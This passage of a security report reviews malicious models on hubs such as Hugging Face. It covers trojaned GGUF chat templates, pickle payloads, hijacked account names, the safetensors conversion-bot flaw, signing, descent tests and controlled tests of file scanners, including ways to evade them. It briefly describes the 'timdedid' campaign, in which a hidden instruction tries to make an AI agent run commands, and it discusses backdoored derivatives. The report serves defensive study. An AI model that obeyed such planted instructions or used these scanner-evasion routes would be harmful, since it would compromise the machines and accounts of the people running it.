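Suppose a company downloaded the first `Mir2k` model on 23 November and inspected its chat template. The template was harmless that day, and the company's copy would stay harmless. But if someone set up a second server on 27 November and downloaded the model again, relying on the earlier approval, that server would receive a different file under the same name.

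Pinning the revision prevents this. So does checking against a recorded hash, since the template is part of the GGUF file and changing it changes the hash. KIberblick recommends recording both, distributing exactly the approved file within the team and rechecking every new version. For safetensors models, the hashes also need to cover the small files, because one of them usually contains the template.

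The version from 22 November had a clean template but already contained the trojan after the weights, so a company that inspected only the template before pinning that version would have kept an infected file. The trojan could not start by itself, but it still should not be on a company server. A check of the whole file would have found it on the first day.

Old approvals are also worth revisiting when researchers learn about a new attack. On 27 November, Düzgün published the hashes of the malicious files and rules for recognising them. A company can use these to search its servers and internal registries for copies it approved before anyone knew what to look for.

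### What the attackers needed from their victims

The campaigns relied on pickle, on users who had enabled repository code, or on someone following the attacker's instructions. The last column of the table applies to operators who use a current PyTorch version with its restricted loader on and leave `trust_remote_code` off.

| Campaign | What had to happen | Effect of the cautious settings |
|---|---|---|
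| Three sets of pickle files, 2025 to 2026 | Someone loads the file without restrictions | Blocked |
| Fake Privacy Filter, May 2026 | Someone runs a script by hand | None |
| Fake Qwen2 miners, autumn 2026 | The operator has turned on `trust_remote_code` | Blocked |
| AI agent's fake models, November 2026 | `trust_remote_code` is on, a pickle loads without restrictions, or a server renders the template in ordinary Jinja | Blocked, except for the template |
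| `Mir2k`, November 2026 | Someone pastes a command that the model prints | None |
| `timdedid`, November 2026 | An agent obeys a hidden instruction and may run commands | None |

The two settings would have stopped most of these campaigns, so they are clearly worth using. None of the attackers needed the flaws that researchers found in the restricted loader or in the `trust_remote_code` check. The AI agent's template came closest to needing such a flaw, since it relied on servers with the same weakness that llama-cpp-python once had.

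Even a perfect loader would not have stopped the other three campaigns. The fake Privacy Filter relied on social engineering, as did the last step of the `Mir2k` attack, which used the GGUF format only to store the program. The `timdedid` attack tried to deceive an agent instead of a person. To guard against these attacks, it helps to run only the model-suggested commands one understands, and to keep agents that can run commands off machines that hold real accounts.

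The `Mir2k` models were also harder to recognise as fakes because they answered questions normally, apart from the odd line at the start. Rapid7's files, the March Qwen2 imitation, the most popular miner and the AI agent's models had no real weights, so a user would soon have noticed that something was wrong.

### Downloads and victims

Düzgün claims more than 2,400 victims in the headline but explains in the text that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people. The number of people affected could be far lower, since a victim of `Mir2k` also had to paste the command into PowerShell. Faisal cites a later count of 2,807 downloads on 28 November. Some of the extra 379 may well have come from researchers who had read the report and wanted samples.

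Most of the companies behind these reports sell security products. ReversingLabs, for example, credits its own scanner with the discovery and ends by inviting pickle users to get in touch. These companies benefit when a threat looks large, and they find the kinds of attack their tools look for. I still trust their accounts of what the files did, because they published hashes and addresses that others can check, as KIberblick did with its hash match on Ollama. Their numbers also aren't always self-serving. HiddenLayer warned readers that the figure of 244,000 downloads was probably fake.

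The mining campaign provides the best evidence of real victims, because cryptocurrency payments leave a public trace. Pluto Security estimates that the attacker's main wallet received about $5,000. That is roughly 18 cents for each download of the most popular model, which suggests that only a small fraction of the downloads led to a machine that mined for long. Pluto Security also saw nine machines, probably from a single cluster, start mining at the same moment and stop about six minutes later, perhaps because an administrator had noticed.

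## Studies of derivatives, names and provenance

The accounts behind the GGUF trojans offered derivatives, and many people have a practical reason to download a derivative instead of the original model.

### Why people run derivatives

Developers usually release a language model as safetensors files at 16-bit precision, which are too large for most personal computers. Bin Adil and Aamir (2026), in *modelDNA*, put a model with 7 billion parameters at roughly 15 GB. A 4-bit GGUF version of Mistral-7B takes up 4.4 GB. Someone other than the developer often makes the smaller file.

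*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analysed Hugging Face's download history up to August 2025, counting at most one download per user per day. Among models less than a year old, three groups that mainly repackage other people's models had over 22 percent of downloads. The largest, lmstudio-community, had 16.4 percent, more than the official accounts of DeepSeek and Qwen combined. Among the most popular models, quantized versions' share of downloads rose from 1.1 percent in 2023 to 12.2 percent in 2025.

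These figures show that many people run derivatives, but not that most do. *The ATOM Report* (2026) explains that a company can download a model once and reuse its own copy, while automated tests may download a small model repeatedly. It also notes that re-uploads in GGUF and in MLX, a format for Apple computers, are especially common for small, popular models. Derivatives are therefore probably the norm on personal computers and less common on company servers.

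### What users of a derivative lose

A derivative usually comes from a different account, so the original developer's name and verification badge no longer show who made the files. The developer's test results apply only to the original weights, and the altered weights can contain a backdoor. Nobody requires the new uploader to repeat the tests.

Derivatives also tend to have less documentation than their parent models. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, a study of 1.86 million Hugging Face models by Laufer and colleagues, found that the parent's model card was on average about twice as long as the derivative's, and that about 30 percent of derivatives had cards with wording that suggests a program wrote them. In 15 percent of about 320,000 parent-derivative pairs, the two models had different licences. For example, Google's Gemma licence requires anyone who passes on a derivative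 to include the licence agreement, yet uploaders most often replaced it with the permissive Apache 2.0 or MIT licence. A company that reads only the derivative's page could easily misjudge what it is allowed to do with the model.

Some derivatives also lose the benefit of a safe file format. The developers of Llama 4, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 released all three as safetensors, but Kellas and colleagues cite five repositories with fine-tunes of these models that include an extra pickle file. They don't estimate how common such repositories are. The pickle file records the training settings, which a server doesn't need to run the model, so an operator can leave the file out of the download.

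### Family trees and the base-model field

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* also linked models into family trees. The tree for IBM's Granite 3.1 has 147 models over five generations. IBM's model has 18 direct derivatives, of which 5 are fine-tunes and 13 are quantized versions. The other 128 models all descend from two of the fine-tunes. A backdoor in either of these two could have spread to dozens of models whose users had never heard of that fine-tune.

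The links in these trees come from the `base_model` field, which uploaders fill in themselves. An uploader can name a famous model to borrow its reputation, or leave the field empty to hide where the weights came from. Bin Adil and Aamir cite a study by Horwitz and colleagues in which more than 60 percent of models on the hub had no documented parent. The trees therefore leave out a large part of the hub, and some of their links may be wrong.

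The text of a model card can sometimes identify a derivative's parent when the metadata doesn't. *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) tested this on 2,055 derivatives with known parents, after the benchmark's makers had removed the `base_model` field from the cards. A simple program that listed the model names in each card in order of appearance put the right parent first in 54.2 percent of cases, compared with 44.2 percent for a trained method that used the hub's network of links. Both methods depend on what people have recorded, so neither can detect when an uploader lies about a model's parent.

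Even an accurate `base_model` entry covers only part of a model's ancestry. *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* (2026) traced everything that public documents connect to a few recent models, including models that helped produce their training data. Olmo 3 Instruct, an unusually well-documented model, had 409 ancestors up to eight steps back. The study treats such totals as minimums because it could not count undocumented ancestors.

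### Abandoned account names

The account in a repository's name can come under someone else's control. In the Unit 42 report *Model Namespace Reuse*, Saraf and Balassiano (2025) showed two ways this can happen on Hugging Face.

If an organisation deletes its account, anyone can register the name again and upload a model under the old path. Until someone does, programs that request the model get an error, which gives users a chance to notice. If the organisation transfers the model to a new account before deleting the old one, Hugging Face redirects requests from the old name to the new one. When a stranger then registers the old name, the redirect stops and users receive the stranger's model. Their code keeps working unchanged, so they get no error to alert them.

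Saraf and Balassiano tested the attack on two cloud services that offer Hugging Face models in their own catalogues, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. On each, they found models whose authors had deleted their accounts. They registered an abandoned name and uploaded a model containing a reverse shell. When they deployed it through the catalogue, they gained access to the machine that ran it. On Google's service, the model ran in a container with limited access to the rest of the cloud. On Microsoft's, they obtained the permissions of the model's endpoint, which could give an attacker a foothold in a customer's environment. They also found thousands of vulnerable projects on GitHub and several vulnerable models on Kaggle.

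The researchers removed their payloads afterwards and reported no attack by anyone else. They notified Google in February 2025, and it now scans its catalogue daily and blocks deployment of models whose authors have disappeared. Saraf and Balassiano also discussed the problem with Microsoft and Hugging Face, but described no change by either and wrote that the risk still existed. The daily scan protects only people who deploy through Google's catalogue, not the GitHub projects, which load models directly from Hugging Face.

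### Look-alike accounts

Attackers can publish a fake model without taking over an abandoned name. The fake Privacy Filter of May 2026, for example, came from an account that OpenAI had never owned.

The deception can also work on a company's own staff. *Organization Confusion on Hugging Face*, a case study in a database of AI risks, describes a researcher who registered a company's name as an unverified organisation on the hub. Employees found the account, believed it was official and joined. This was a demonstration, but an attacker who did the same could obtain any private models employees uploaded. Companies can reduce the risk by registering their own names early and telling staff which account is theirs.

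### The attack on the conversion bot

Users who avoid look-alike repositories still rely on the people and programs that can change the genuine one. In February 2024, HiddenLayer's *Hijacking Safetensors Conversion on Hugging Face* showed how an attacker could have abused one such program, a service that converted PyTorch files to safetensors.

The conversion service let anyone enter the name of a public repository. It loaded the repository's PyTorch file and saved the weights as safetensors. An official Hugging Face account, SFconvertbot, then sent the result to the owner as a pull request, a proposed change that the owner can accept or reject. The service read PyTorch files without restrictions, so a malicious pickle could run code inside it.

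HiddenLayer confirmed this on the live service. Its test model ran code there, contacted an outside server and still produced a normal pull request. That code could have accessed the bot's token, which would have let an attacker send changes to any repository on the hub in the bot's name. HiddenLayer did not take the token. On its own imitation of the service, the company also showed that injected code could stay active and affect later users. On the real service, this would have let an attacker alter every model that people submitted.

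The bot had made 42,657 contributions by then, and Google and Microsoft had accepted some of them. HiddenLayer found no sign that anyone had tampered with a model, but it could not rule out an earlier attack. It notified Hugging Face before publishing but doesn't report what Hugging Face changed. Trail of Bits' *EleutherAI Security Assessment* (2023), an audit of the safetensors library, had listed this weakness, code execution in the PyTorch conversion tool, almost a year earlier.

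The attack would have given victims valid safetensors files containing whatever weights the attacker chose. Converting a model to a safe format removes the pickle, but users then have to trust whoever converted it.

### Commit identifiers and file hashes

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, which is always 64 characters for the common function SHA-256. Changing a single weight produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to construct another file with the same hash. If a file's hash matches a recorded hash, the file is identical to the one the recorded hash was computed from.

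A commit identifier applies the same idea to a whole repository. Hugging Face repositories use Git, which tracks versions of files. For each large weight file, Git stores a small pointer that contains the file's SHA-256 hash. It then hashes the list of all files, and hashes the result again together with the date, the author and the previous commit's identifier. Altering any file therefore produces a new identifier. A branch name such as `main` or a version label such as `v1.0` can stay the same when the files change, because the owner can move it to another commit.

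Pinning a commit would stop the attack that Saraf and Balassiano demonstrated. A stranger who registers an abandoned name can't recreate the old commit, so the load fails with an error. Pinning also prevents users from loading files that a legitimate owner, or someone who has hijacked the owner's account, swaps in later. The table compares pinning with two other checks.

| Situation | Pinned commit | Recorded hash, checked before each load | Signature from the expected publisher |
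|---|---|---|---|
| The owner replaces the files | Stops it | Stops it | No protection if the owner signs the new files |
| A stranger registers an abandoned name | Stops it | Stops it | Stops it |
| Someone alters the local copy | No protection | Stops it | Stops it if the operator verifies just before loading |
| The operator chose a look-alike | No protection | Stops it only if the hash came from the real publisher | Stops it |
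| The publisher's files were malicious from the start | No protection | No protection | No protection |

A pin covers only one repository, so an adapter's base model and any code that `auto_map` references in another repository need their own pins. A pinned model also doesn't receive fixes, so someone has to review new versions and decide when to upgrade.

If the owner deletes the repository, a pinned load fails too. Saraf and Balassiano recommend keeping a copy of important models in storage the organisation controls, after scanning and verifying them. They also suggest searching source code for model names, including in comments and default settings, where they found many references to abandoned accounts.

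### What a signature proves

Unlike a hash, a digital signature can at least partly identify who made a file, because only someone with the right private key can produce the signature and anyone with the matching public key can check it.

Hugging Face has long let uploaders sign their commits, but *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) found signed commits in only 132 of 63,182 repositories, or 0.21 percent. Without a signature, an attacker who gains write access can make a commit under a real maintainer's name. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) found that Hugging Face did not publish its users' public keys. The researchers therefore had to rely on the hub's website to check whether a signature was valid, which is little help when the hub itself might be compromised.

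A newer standard works independently of any hub. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, presented it on behalf of the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper by the Coalition for Secure AI, describes the steps:

1. The publisher hashes every file in the model and lists the hashes in a manifest.
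2. The publisher signs the manifest and stores the signature in a separate file.
3. The user checks that the signature is valid and belongs to the publisher they expected.
4. The user hashes the downloaded files and compares the results with the manifest.

Signing the whole list of model files prevents an attacker from combining genuine weights with a different configuration or template. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* introduces a tool for signing and verification. Its verification command requires the user to enter the signer's identity and the login service that confirms it, so the user must already know who should have signed.

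Since March 2025, Nvidia has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue, according to CoSAI. HiddenLayer, which helped write the signing standard, reports that Kaggle is adopting it too. But a signature protects only users who check it. Nvidia's *Model Signature Verification* says the company's model servers compare checksums automatically, but operators must install other software and check the signature separately.

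Signing eliminates the risk of a malicious or compromised hub altering a model only for operators who refuse unsigned models and have a list of the publishers they accept. CoSAI's claim that signing completely eliminates this risk is too strong, because a hub could delete the signature file, and as long as most models have none, few users would find its absence strange.

#### A correctly signed malicious derivative

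Suppose an attacker downloads a signed Nvidia model and checks that it is genuine. They fine-tune it to add a backdoor, convert it to GGUF and sign the new file with their own identity. A user who checks the file against that identity will find the signature valid, because the file hasn't changed since the attacker signed it.

A check for Nvidia's signature would fail on the attacker's model, but it would also fail on every honest quantized version by a third party. CoSAI proposes chains of signatures, in which each derivative's signed record refers to its parent. Such a chain would correctly show that the attacker started from Nvidia's model, but the attacker would write the description of the fine-tuning and could leave out the backdoor.

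Signatures still help after someone discovers an attack, because users can reject everything else from the same signer. This matters most for publishers with a reputation to lose. The `Mir2k` account, by contrast, was only days old when it distributed its trojans. Its owner could have signed both models and started again under another name.

### Tests of model descent

Researchers have also developed ways to check a model's stated parent by examining its weights. These methods work because fine-tuning usually changes each weight very little, while models trained separately have unrelated weights, even if their architecture is identical.

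Bin Adil and Aamir's tool, modelDNA, compares weights at the same positions in two models by calculating their cosine similarity, which is 1 for a perfect match and close to 0 for unrelated weights. A 4-bit copy of Mistral-7B scored 0.998 against the original and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape. The tool combines this score with three other comparisons, such as how widely the weights vary from layer to layer, to estimate the probability that one model descends from the other. It needs only 100 to 300 MB of a 7-billion-parameter model and takes about two minutes.

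The main test used models whose publishers had documented the parent model outside the `base_model` field. The tool identified the right parent for all 13 models it scored. It made no false matches in 107 comparisons between unrelated models, using a threshold of 90 percent probability. Because the test was small, these results are still compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a false match rate of almost 3 percent and a miss rate of about 20 percent. The highest score for an unrelated pair was 0.66, within the tool's inconclusive range of 0.50 to 0.90, although the paper describes that range as empty.

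Bin Adil and Aamir left two difficult models out of the score. The tool found no match for SOLAR-10.7B, whose developers had expanded its parent from 32 layers to 48. For a model in GPTQ, another quantized format, the tool ranked the right parent first but gave no verdict. Comparing weights cannot detect distillation, in which a new model learns from another model's answers without copying its weights. Someone who wants to hide a model's origin can also rearrange its weights without changing the model's behavior, which defeats three of the tool's four comparisons.

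#### Merged models

A merge has several parents, and modelDNA can estimate how much each contributed. If *y* is the sample of weights from the merged model and *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on are the samples from its parents, most merging methods give approximately

*y* ≈ α₁*x*₁ + α₂*x*₂ + …, where the α values add up to 1.

The parents usually come from the same base model and are almost identical, which makes a direct calculation unreliable. The tool therefore subtracts the base model's sample, *x*₀, from each of the others, leaving only what each fine-tune changed:

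*y* − *x*₀ ≈ α₁(*x*₁ − *x*₀) + α₂(*x*₂ − *x*₀) + …

Monarch-7B's creator had published merge proportions of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, and the tool recovered 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. It still labelled the result ambiguous because the evidence of a merge fell below its threshold. The user also has to supply the list of possible parents, and an incomplete list gives misleading proportions.

#### Comparing outputs

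Other tests compare the outputs of two models. The test in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) reports a relationship when the outputs agree more often than expected for unrelated models. Extensive fine-tuning can hide a real relationship, and separately trained models can resemble each other by chance. A stricter threshold reduces false matches, and more samples make real relationships easier to detect. *Stemma* (2026) needs only text from the suspect model but assumes that nobody has adapted the model to evade the test. These methods are useful for investigating a hosted service, but people who self-host have the weights and can compare those directly.

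Similarity also doesn't show which of two related models came first. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) tries to recover whole family trees, but its test trees had only seven or nine models each, far fewer than the Granite family.

#### Why a confirmed parent is not enough

The main difficulty for security is that a tampered derivative still descends from its stated parent. One harmless fine-tune of Llama 2 in modelDNA's test scored 0.9998 against the original, and the tool misclassified it as a quantized copy. Bin Adil and Aamir warn that at 4 bits or fewer, the tool can't reliably distinguish quantization from light fine-tuning. An attacker's small change could be just as hard to detect. The comparison also excludes the chat template and any data after the weights, where the `Mir2k` attack was.

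A descent test can reveal that a model's stated origin is false, but it can't show that a genuine derivative is safe. An organisation with enough disk space can avoid relying on an unknown converter by downloading the developer's original safetensors files, checking their hashes or signature, and making its own quantized copy.

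## Controlled tests of file scanners

A model from a known source can still contain files that run malicious code, so many organisations also scan files before loading them. The searches of whole hubs can't measure how accurate scanners are, because nobody knows how many malicious files the searches missed. In a controlled test, researchers run each scanner on files already known to be malicious or harmless, then count the malicious files it misses and the harmless ones it flags.

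### How scanners examine a file

Most model scanners read a pickle's instructions without executing them. They list every function the file would import and compare the names with a denylist or an allowlist. Picklescan and ModelScan, two free tools, use denylists. ModelScan comes from Protect AI, which also runs a commercial scanning service called Guardian.

Fickling, a free tool from the security company Trail of Bits, can turn a pickle back into readable Python code. Trail of Bits' *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) introduces a scanner that uses an allowlist, so any import not on the list raises an alert.

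Listing a file's imports is fast and safe because nothing in the file runs. But a function's name gives little indication of how the file uses it, which is why `getattr` caused so many false alarms in the hub-wide searches.

The antivirus program ClamAV compares files with signatures of known malware. Its developer, Cisco, has added checks for dangerous pickle content in formats such as `.pt` and `.pkl`.

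ModelTracer loads the model and records its system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system. It raises an alert if the model starts another program, opens a network connection or changes a file's permissions. This reveals what the file does, regardless of how the attacker wrote it. But the scan has to run on an isolated machine and can't detect a payload that stays inactive during the test.

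SafePickle, which Ohayon, Gilkarov and Dubin (2026), in *SafePickle*, describe, learns from examples. It calculates what share of a pickle's instructions belongs to each type:

*fᵢ* = (number of instructions of type *i*) / (number of all instructions)

If a pickle has 200 instructions and 6 of them are REDUCE, the share for REDUCE is 0.03. A classifier trained on labelled files uses the shares of all instruction types to predict whether a new file is malicious. The shares don't include function names, so choosing an obscure function doesn't help an attacker. But the classifier can't distinguish a harmless file from a malicious one with the same mix of instructions.

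### Hugging Face's scanners and labels

Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning* documentation page says that the hub scans every file in a repository at each commit. A file without a badge is not necessarily safe, because its scan may be pending or may have failed.

Besides ClamAV, Guardian and JFrog's scanner, the hub now shows results from VirusTotal, a service that combines many antivirus engines. The hub also runs its own version of Picklescan, which uses a denylist and an allowlist and marks any import that is on neither as suspicious. Hugging Face shows users the imports so that they can judge for themselves. JFrog's scanner analyses any code it finds for harmful behaviour, which Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* presents as a way to reduce false alarms.

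Digregorio and colleagues found that the final label is the most severe verdict from any scanner. This rule reduces misses but increases false alarms. For example, if two scanners each missed 10 percent of malicious files and flagged 6 percent of harmless ones, and their errors were independent, together they would miss 1 percent of malicious files and flag almost 12 percent of harmless ones. In practice the benefit is smaller, because scanners with similar designs tend to miss the same files.

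#### Labels on known exploits

Digregorio and colleagues tested the labels with Hugging Face's permission. They uploaded working exploits for the Keras and Skops flaws they had found, several weeks after the flaws became public. For comparison, they added Keras models with a harmless Lambda layer, a malicious one or none.

| Uploaded file | Protect AI | JFrog | Final label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two malicious Skops files | No issue | Not a model | Safe |
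| Malicious pickle for the Skops model card flaw | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Exploit for the first Keras flaw | Unsafe | No issue | Unsafe |
| Exploit for the second Keras flaw | Suspicious | Stuck in the queue | None |
| Malicious Lambda layer, `.keras` | No issue | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Malicious Lambda layer, HDF5 | No result | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Harmless Lambda layer, both formats | Suspicious | Unsafe | Unsafe |
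| No Lambda layer, both formats | No issue | No issue | Safe |

ClamAV reported no issue for any of them, and Picklescan classified none of them as a pickle, although one was.

Combining the scanners' verdicts helped with the first Keras exploit, which only Protect AI detected. Protect AI had added a rule for this kind of attack after the researchers' CVE became public. But the hub gave the same label to a harmless Lambda layer as to one that opened a command shell. The "Safe" label on the Skops files was worse, because none of the scanners supported the format and the files should have been labeled "not scanned".

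### Error rates in three tests

Kellas and colleagues tested two scanners on 84 malicious models, some real and some made for research, and 252 harmless models from Hugging Face. ModelScan missed 9 malicious models (10.7 percent) and wrongly flagged 16 harmless ones (6.3 percent). ModelTracer flagged no harmless models but missed 40 malicious ones (47.6 percent).

ModelTracer missed 40 of the 84 files, but its result is probably better than it looks. Ali and Case found that 23 of the files did nothing harmful, and a tool that watches for harmful behaviour has good reason not to flag them. If all 23 were among ModelTracer's misses, it missed 17 of the other 61 files, or 28 percent.

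Two studies published in 2026 tested more scanners. Ohayon and colleagues used their own collection of 648 harmless and 79 malicious files from Hugging Face, then the collection Kellas and colleagues assembled. *ShadowPickle*, by Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, used 3,000 harmless models and 3,000 malicious files created by inserting malicious code into popular text-generation models. The table gives the share of malicious files each scanner missed, followed by the share of harmless files it flagged.

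| Tool | Kellas and colleagues | Ohayon and colleagues, own files | Ohayon and colleagues, Kellas collection | Pradhan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picklescan | Not tested | 3% / 100% | 3% / 7% | 100% / 0% |
| ModelScan | 11% / 6% | 0% / 100% | 0% / 100% | 100% / 0% |
| Fickling | Not tested | 43% / 14% | 12% / 43% | 0% / 94% |
| ModelTracer | 48% / 0% | Not tested | Not tested | 11% / 0% |
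| ClamAV | Not tested | 96% / under 1% | 73% / 1% | Not tested locally |
| SafePickle | Not tested | 13% / 3% | 7% / 39% | Not tested |

Results for ModelScan vary too much for any of them to be taken as its general error rate. On essentially the same collection, one team found that it flagged 6 percent of harmless files and another found that it flagged 100 percent. Ohayon and colleagues counted every issue ModelScan reported as a detection, which may explain part of the difference.

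Pradhan and colleagues found no false alarms from Picklescan or ModelScan, but how they selected files made this result likely. They accepted a model as harmless only if Hugging Face's scanners had not flagged it, and those scanners include some closely related to both tools.

#### SafePickle on unfamiliar files

SafePickle did well on files from the collection it was trained on. On the collection from Kellas and colleagues, it wrongly flagged 39 percent of harmless files, while Picklescan wrongly flagged 7 percent and caught slightly more of the malicious ones. This contradicts the paper's conclusion that SafePickle consistently outperforms existing scanners.

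SafePickle also did best in the paper's main comparison, with a reported F1 score of 90 percent against 63 percent for the best existing scanner. F1 combines the share of malicious files caught with the share of alerts that are correct. SafePickle's percentages are consistent with a test set of 16 malicious and 130 harmless files, in which it misjudged 2 of the malicious files and 4 of the harmless ones. With those counts, 90 percent is the average of separate scores for malicious and harmless files, whereas the scores for Picklescan and ClamAV cover only malicious files. Calculated the same way as theirs, SafePickle's score is about 82 percent, which is still the highest in that test but is based on only 16 malicious files.

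SafePickle's best result was on malicious pickles inside compressed files and nested archives. It caught all nine samples designed to evade scanners, and most other tools failed to read them. However, Ohayon and colleagues did not report a matching test on harmless compressed files, so it isn't clear how often SafePickle would wrongly flag those.

#### How evasive ShadowPickle is

Pradhan and colleagues designed three attacks, collectively named ShadowPickle, to evade scanners. In July 2026 they reported that the attacks evade ten scanners and four hubs. They ran five of the scanners themselves, including PyTorch's restricted loader, and the other five are on Hugging Face.

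Fickling flagged all 3,000 malicious files but also 2,834 of the 3,000 harmless ones, so it would be useless for sorting these models. ModelTracer caught 2,681 of the malicious files and flagged none of the harmless ones. The researchers uploaded only a few examples to Hugging Face, where Picklescan marked two of the three attacks as suspicious and the other scanners found nothing.

Among the other hubs, OpenCSG has a scanner called Gentel, but it never scanned the uploaded repository. ModelScope and GitHub had no scanner for models and raised no warning.

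Picklescan and ModelScan missed all 3,000 ShadowPickle files, yet each caught 84 of 85 files from Zhao and colleagues' collection of malicious Hugging Face models. Denylist scanners therefore work well against the methods that uploaders have mostly used, but can fail completely against an attack designed to evade them.

### Why scanners miss malicious files

#### Unsupported formats

The Skops files passed because no scanner could interpret them. A scanner can also support pickle but miss a pickle inside another kind of file.

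*The Art of Hide and Seek* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, USENIX Security 2026) used a system called PickleCloak to search the code of NumPy, Joblib, PyTorch, TensorFlow/Keras and NeMo for every route by which loading a model can lead to reading a pickle. It found 22, many of which first unpack an archive or decompress a file.

The researchers put an obvious malicious call, which any scanner should recognise, into a file for each of the 22 routes and tested the files with Picklescan, ModelScan, Hugging Face's version of Picklescan and Protect AI's online service. All four missed 19 routes completely, and even the best scanner only partly handled the other three. Because the call was so obvious, the misses must come from the way the scanners opened the files.

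#### Parsers that disagree with the loader

A scanner protects users only if it reads a file the same way as the software that will load it. If the scanner crashes or stops early on an unusual file that PyTorch accepts, the malicious part goes unchecked. Liu and colleagues found nine such errors, either in the scanners or in a Python library the scanners use to open ZIP archives. Seven of them let malicious files get past all four scanners.

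JFrog's *PyTorch Users at Risk* (2025) describes two flaws in Picklescan. In one, Picklescan used a file's extension to decide how to read it, while PyTorch used the file's contents. In the other, a checksum error in an archive stopped the scan but did not stop PyTorch from loading the model. JFrog advises organisations to remove a model if its scan fails for any reason. This is sensible, because a program that treats a crashed scan as a clean result can approve a model that was never fully checked.

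#### Incomplete lists

Python and its common libraries contain far more functions than anyone can review by hand, and many of them call a dangerous function internally. A denylist may include the dangerous function but omit others that call it. Five of ModelScan's nine misses in the test by Kellas and colleagues came from functions that were not on its denylist.

Liu and colleagues looked for such functions systematically. Their program first searched for functions that pass their arguments to a dangerous operation. A language model then wrote a test for each candidate, and the program ran the test to see whether it worked. They found 104 usable functions this way and another 29 by hand. Of the 133, more than half could run arbitrary code, and most of the others could read or write files.

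This time the researchers put each function into an ordinary pickle file that every scanner could read, so the test covered only the scanners' lists. Protect AI's online service did best but missed 89 percent of the functions. The other three scanners missed nearly all of them.

The result for Hugging Face's version of Picklescan depends on whether a warning counts as a detection. When the scanner marks an import as suspicious, Liu and colleagues appear to count a miss, because the scanner leaves the decision to the user. Pradhan and colleagues count it as a detection. The stricter count is probably closer to what happens in practice, since many harmless models also have suspicious imports and users may learn to ignore the warning.

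The third Picklescan flaw that JFrog found also involved its list of dangerous imports. Picklescan had listed a dangerous package but compared exact names, so it marked some parts of the package only as suspicious. Corgea, a security company, published an advisory about other missing entries and recommends treating every unknown import as dangerous. That would catch imports missing from the list, but it could also raise many false alarms, as Fickling did with 2,834.

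ModelTracer also relies on an incomplete list, in its case of system calls. It doesn't treat reading or writing a file as suspicious, so in the test by Kellas and colleagues it missed models that only tampered with files.

#### Trust in a familiar name

An allowlist permits a function by name, without checking that the name still refers to the original code. In one of the three ShadowPickle attacks, the victim's machine has a malicious replacement for a standard Python component. The pickle refers to that component by its normal name, so nothing in the file looks unusual.

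This attack defeated every scanner on Hugging Face. PyTorch's restricted loader stopped only 39 of the 1,000 files, although it had stopped all 2,000 files from the other two attacks. Pradhan and colleagues then added a check for altered components to the restricted loader and to Fickling, which improved both tools' results.

The attack works only if the victim first installs the attacker's software package, which could run malicious code without any help from a model. The attack is therefore a weak argument against allowlists and a better one for checking the packages that a model card tells users to install. Pradhan and colleagues found files listing such packages in 31 of the 3,000 most liked text-generation repositories.

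#### Content that arrives after the scan

A scan result applies only to the version scanned, so an early scan of the `Mir2k` models would have missed the templates their owner added later.

The harmful part may also be outside the scanned file, as with the fake Privacy Filter. In the test by Kellas and colleagues, three of the models that ModelScan missed loaded a second payload at runtime, which the scanner had not examined.

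ModelScan's makers recommend scanning more than once. McRee, who reviewed the tool for the SANS Internet Storm Center, lists three occasions: before loading someone else's model, after training, and before deployment. The last scan can detect a known attack that someone added while the model was in storage, but not a payload that the model will download later.

#### Python files in the repository

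Model scanners mostly examine weight files and not the Python code next to them, which is how the fake Qwen2 miners avoided detection.

Another ShadowPickle attack uses a pickle that names a function the attacker has defined in a separate Python file, so the pickle contains no function from any denylist. Picklescan and ModelScan missed all 1,000 examples. ModelTracer caught 953 because it observed what the code did, and Fickling caught all of them because it didn't recognise the function's name. The attack also required the user to turn off PyTorch's restricted loader.

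### Patches after the tests

JFrog reported the three Picklescan flaws on 29 June 2025, and Picklescan's developer fixed them in version 0.0.31 on 2 September. Anyone running Picklescan locally should use that version or later. Ohayon and colleagues tested version 0.0.30, and Liu and colleagues tested version 0.0.26, so their Picklescan results don't reflect these fixes.

Protect AI upgraded its online service after Liu and colleagues reported problems with nested archives, compressed files and unlisted functions. When Liu and colleagues wrote the first version of their paper in 2025, they had received $6,000 in rewards, and more than 40 of their reports were still awaiting review. By August 2026 their rewards had reached $12,000.

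Closing some of the routes in the loading software would be safer, but not all developers did so. Keras closed one route in version 3.9.0. The developers of TorchServe, a server for PyTorch models, considered theirs an intended feature. Nvidia closed one of two routes in NeMo but postponed closing the other for a year because it could not do so without making the software unusable.

Pradhan and colleagues later tested 57 files based on the functions Liu and colleagues had found. Picklescan caught 7 and ModelScan none, though both were the latest versions. ModelTracer caught 45 and Fickling all 57. Picklescan also caught all five examples of an older attack that hides one pickle behind another, while ModelScan again caught none. The free denylist scanners therefore still miss many attacks that researchers have already published.

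No test shows whether Hugging Face has changed its labels for Skops. JFrog's *Detecting Malicious AI Models* does not list Skops among the formats that the company's scanner supports. It also warns that JFrog's verdict and Hugging Face's label can disagree in either direction.

### Alerts among 100,000 repositories

An error rate of 6.3 percent sounds low, but it can produce an overwhelming number of false alarms when malicious files are rare. Suppose a hub has 100,000 repositories with pickle files and 10 of them are malicious. This is close to the rate of 13 per 100,000 that Zhao and colleagues found. With the error rates that Kellas and colleagues measured, ModelScan would give these results:

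| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | About 9 | About 1 | 10 |
| Harmless | About 6,350 | About 93,640 | 99,990 |

The share of alerts that are real is the number of malicious repositories flagged, divided by all repositories flagged:

(10 × 0.893) / (10 × 0.893 + 99,990 × 0.0635) ≈ 0.0014

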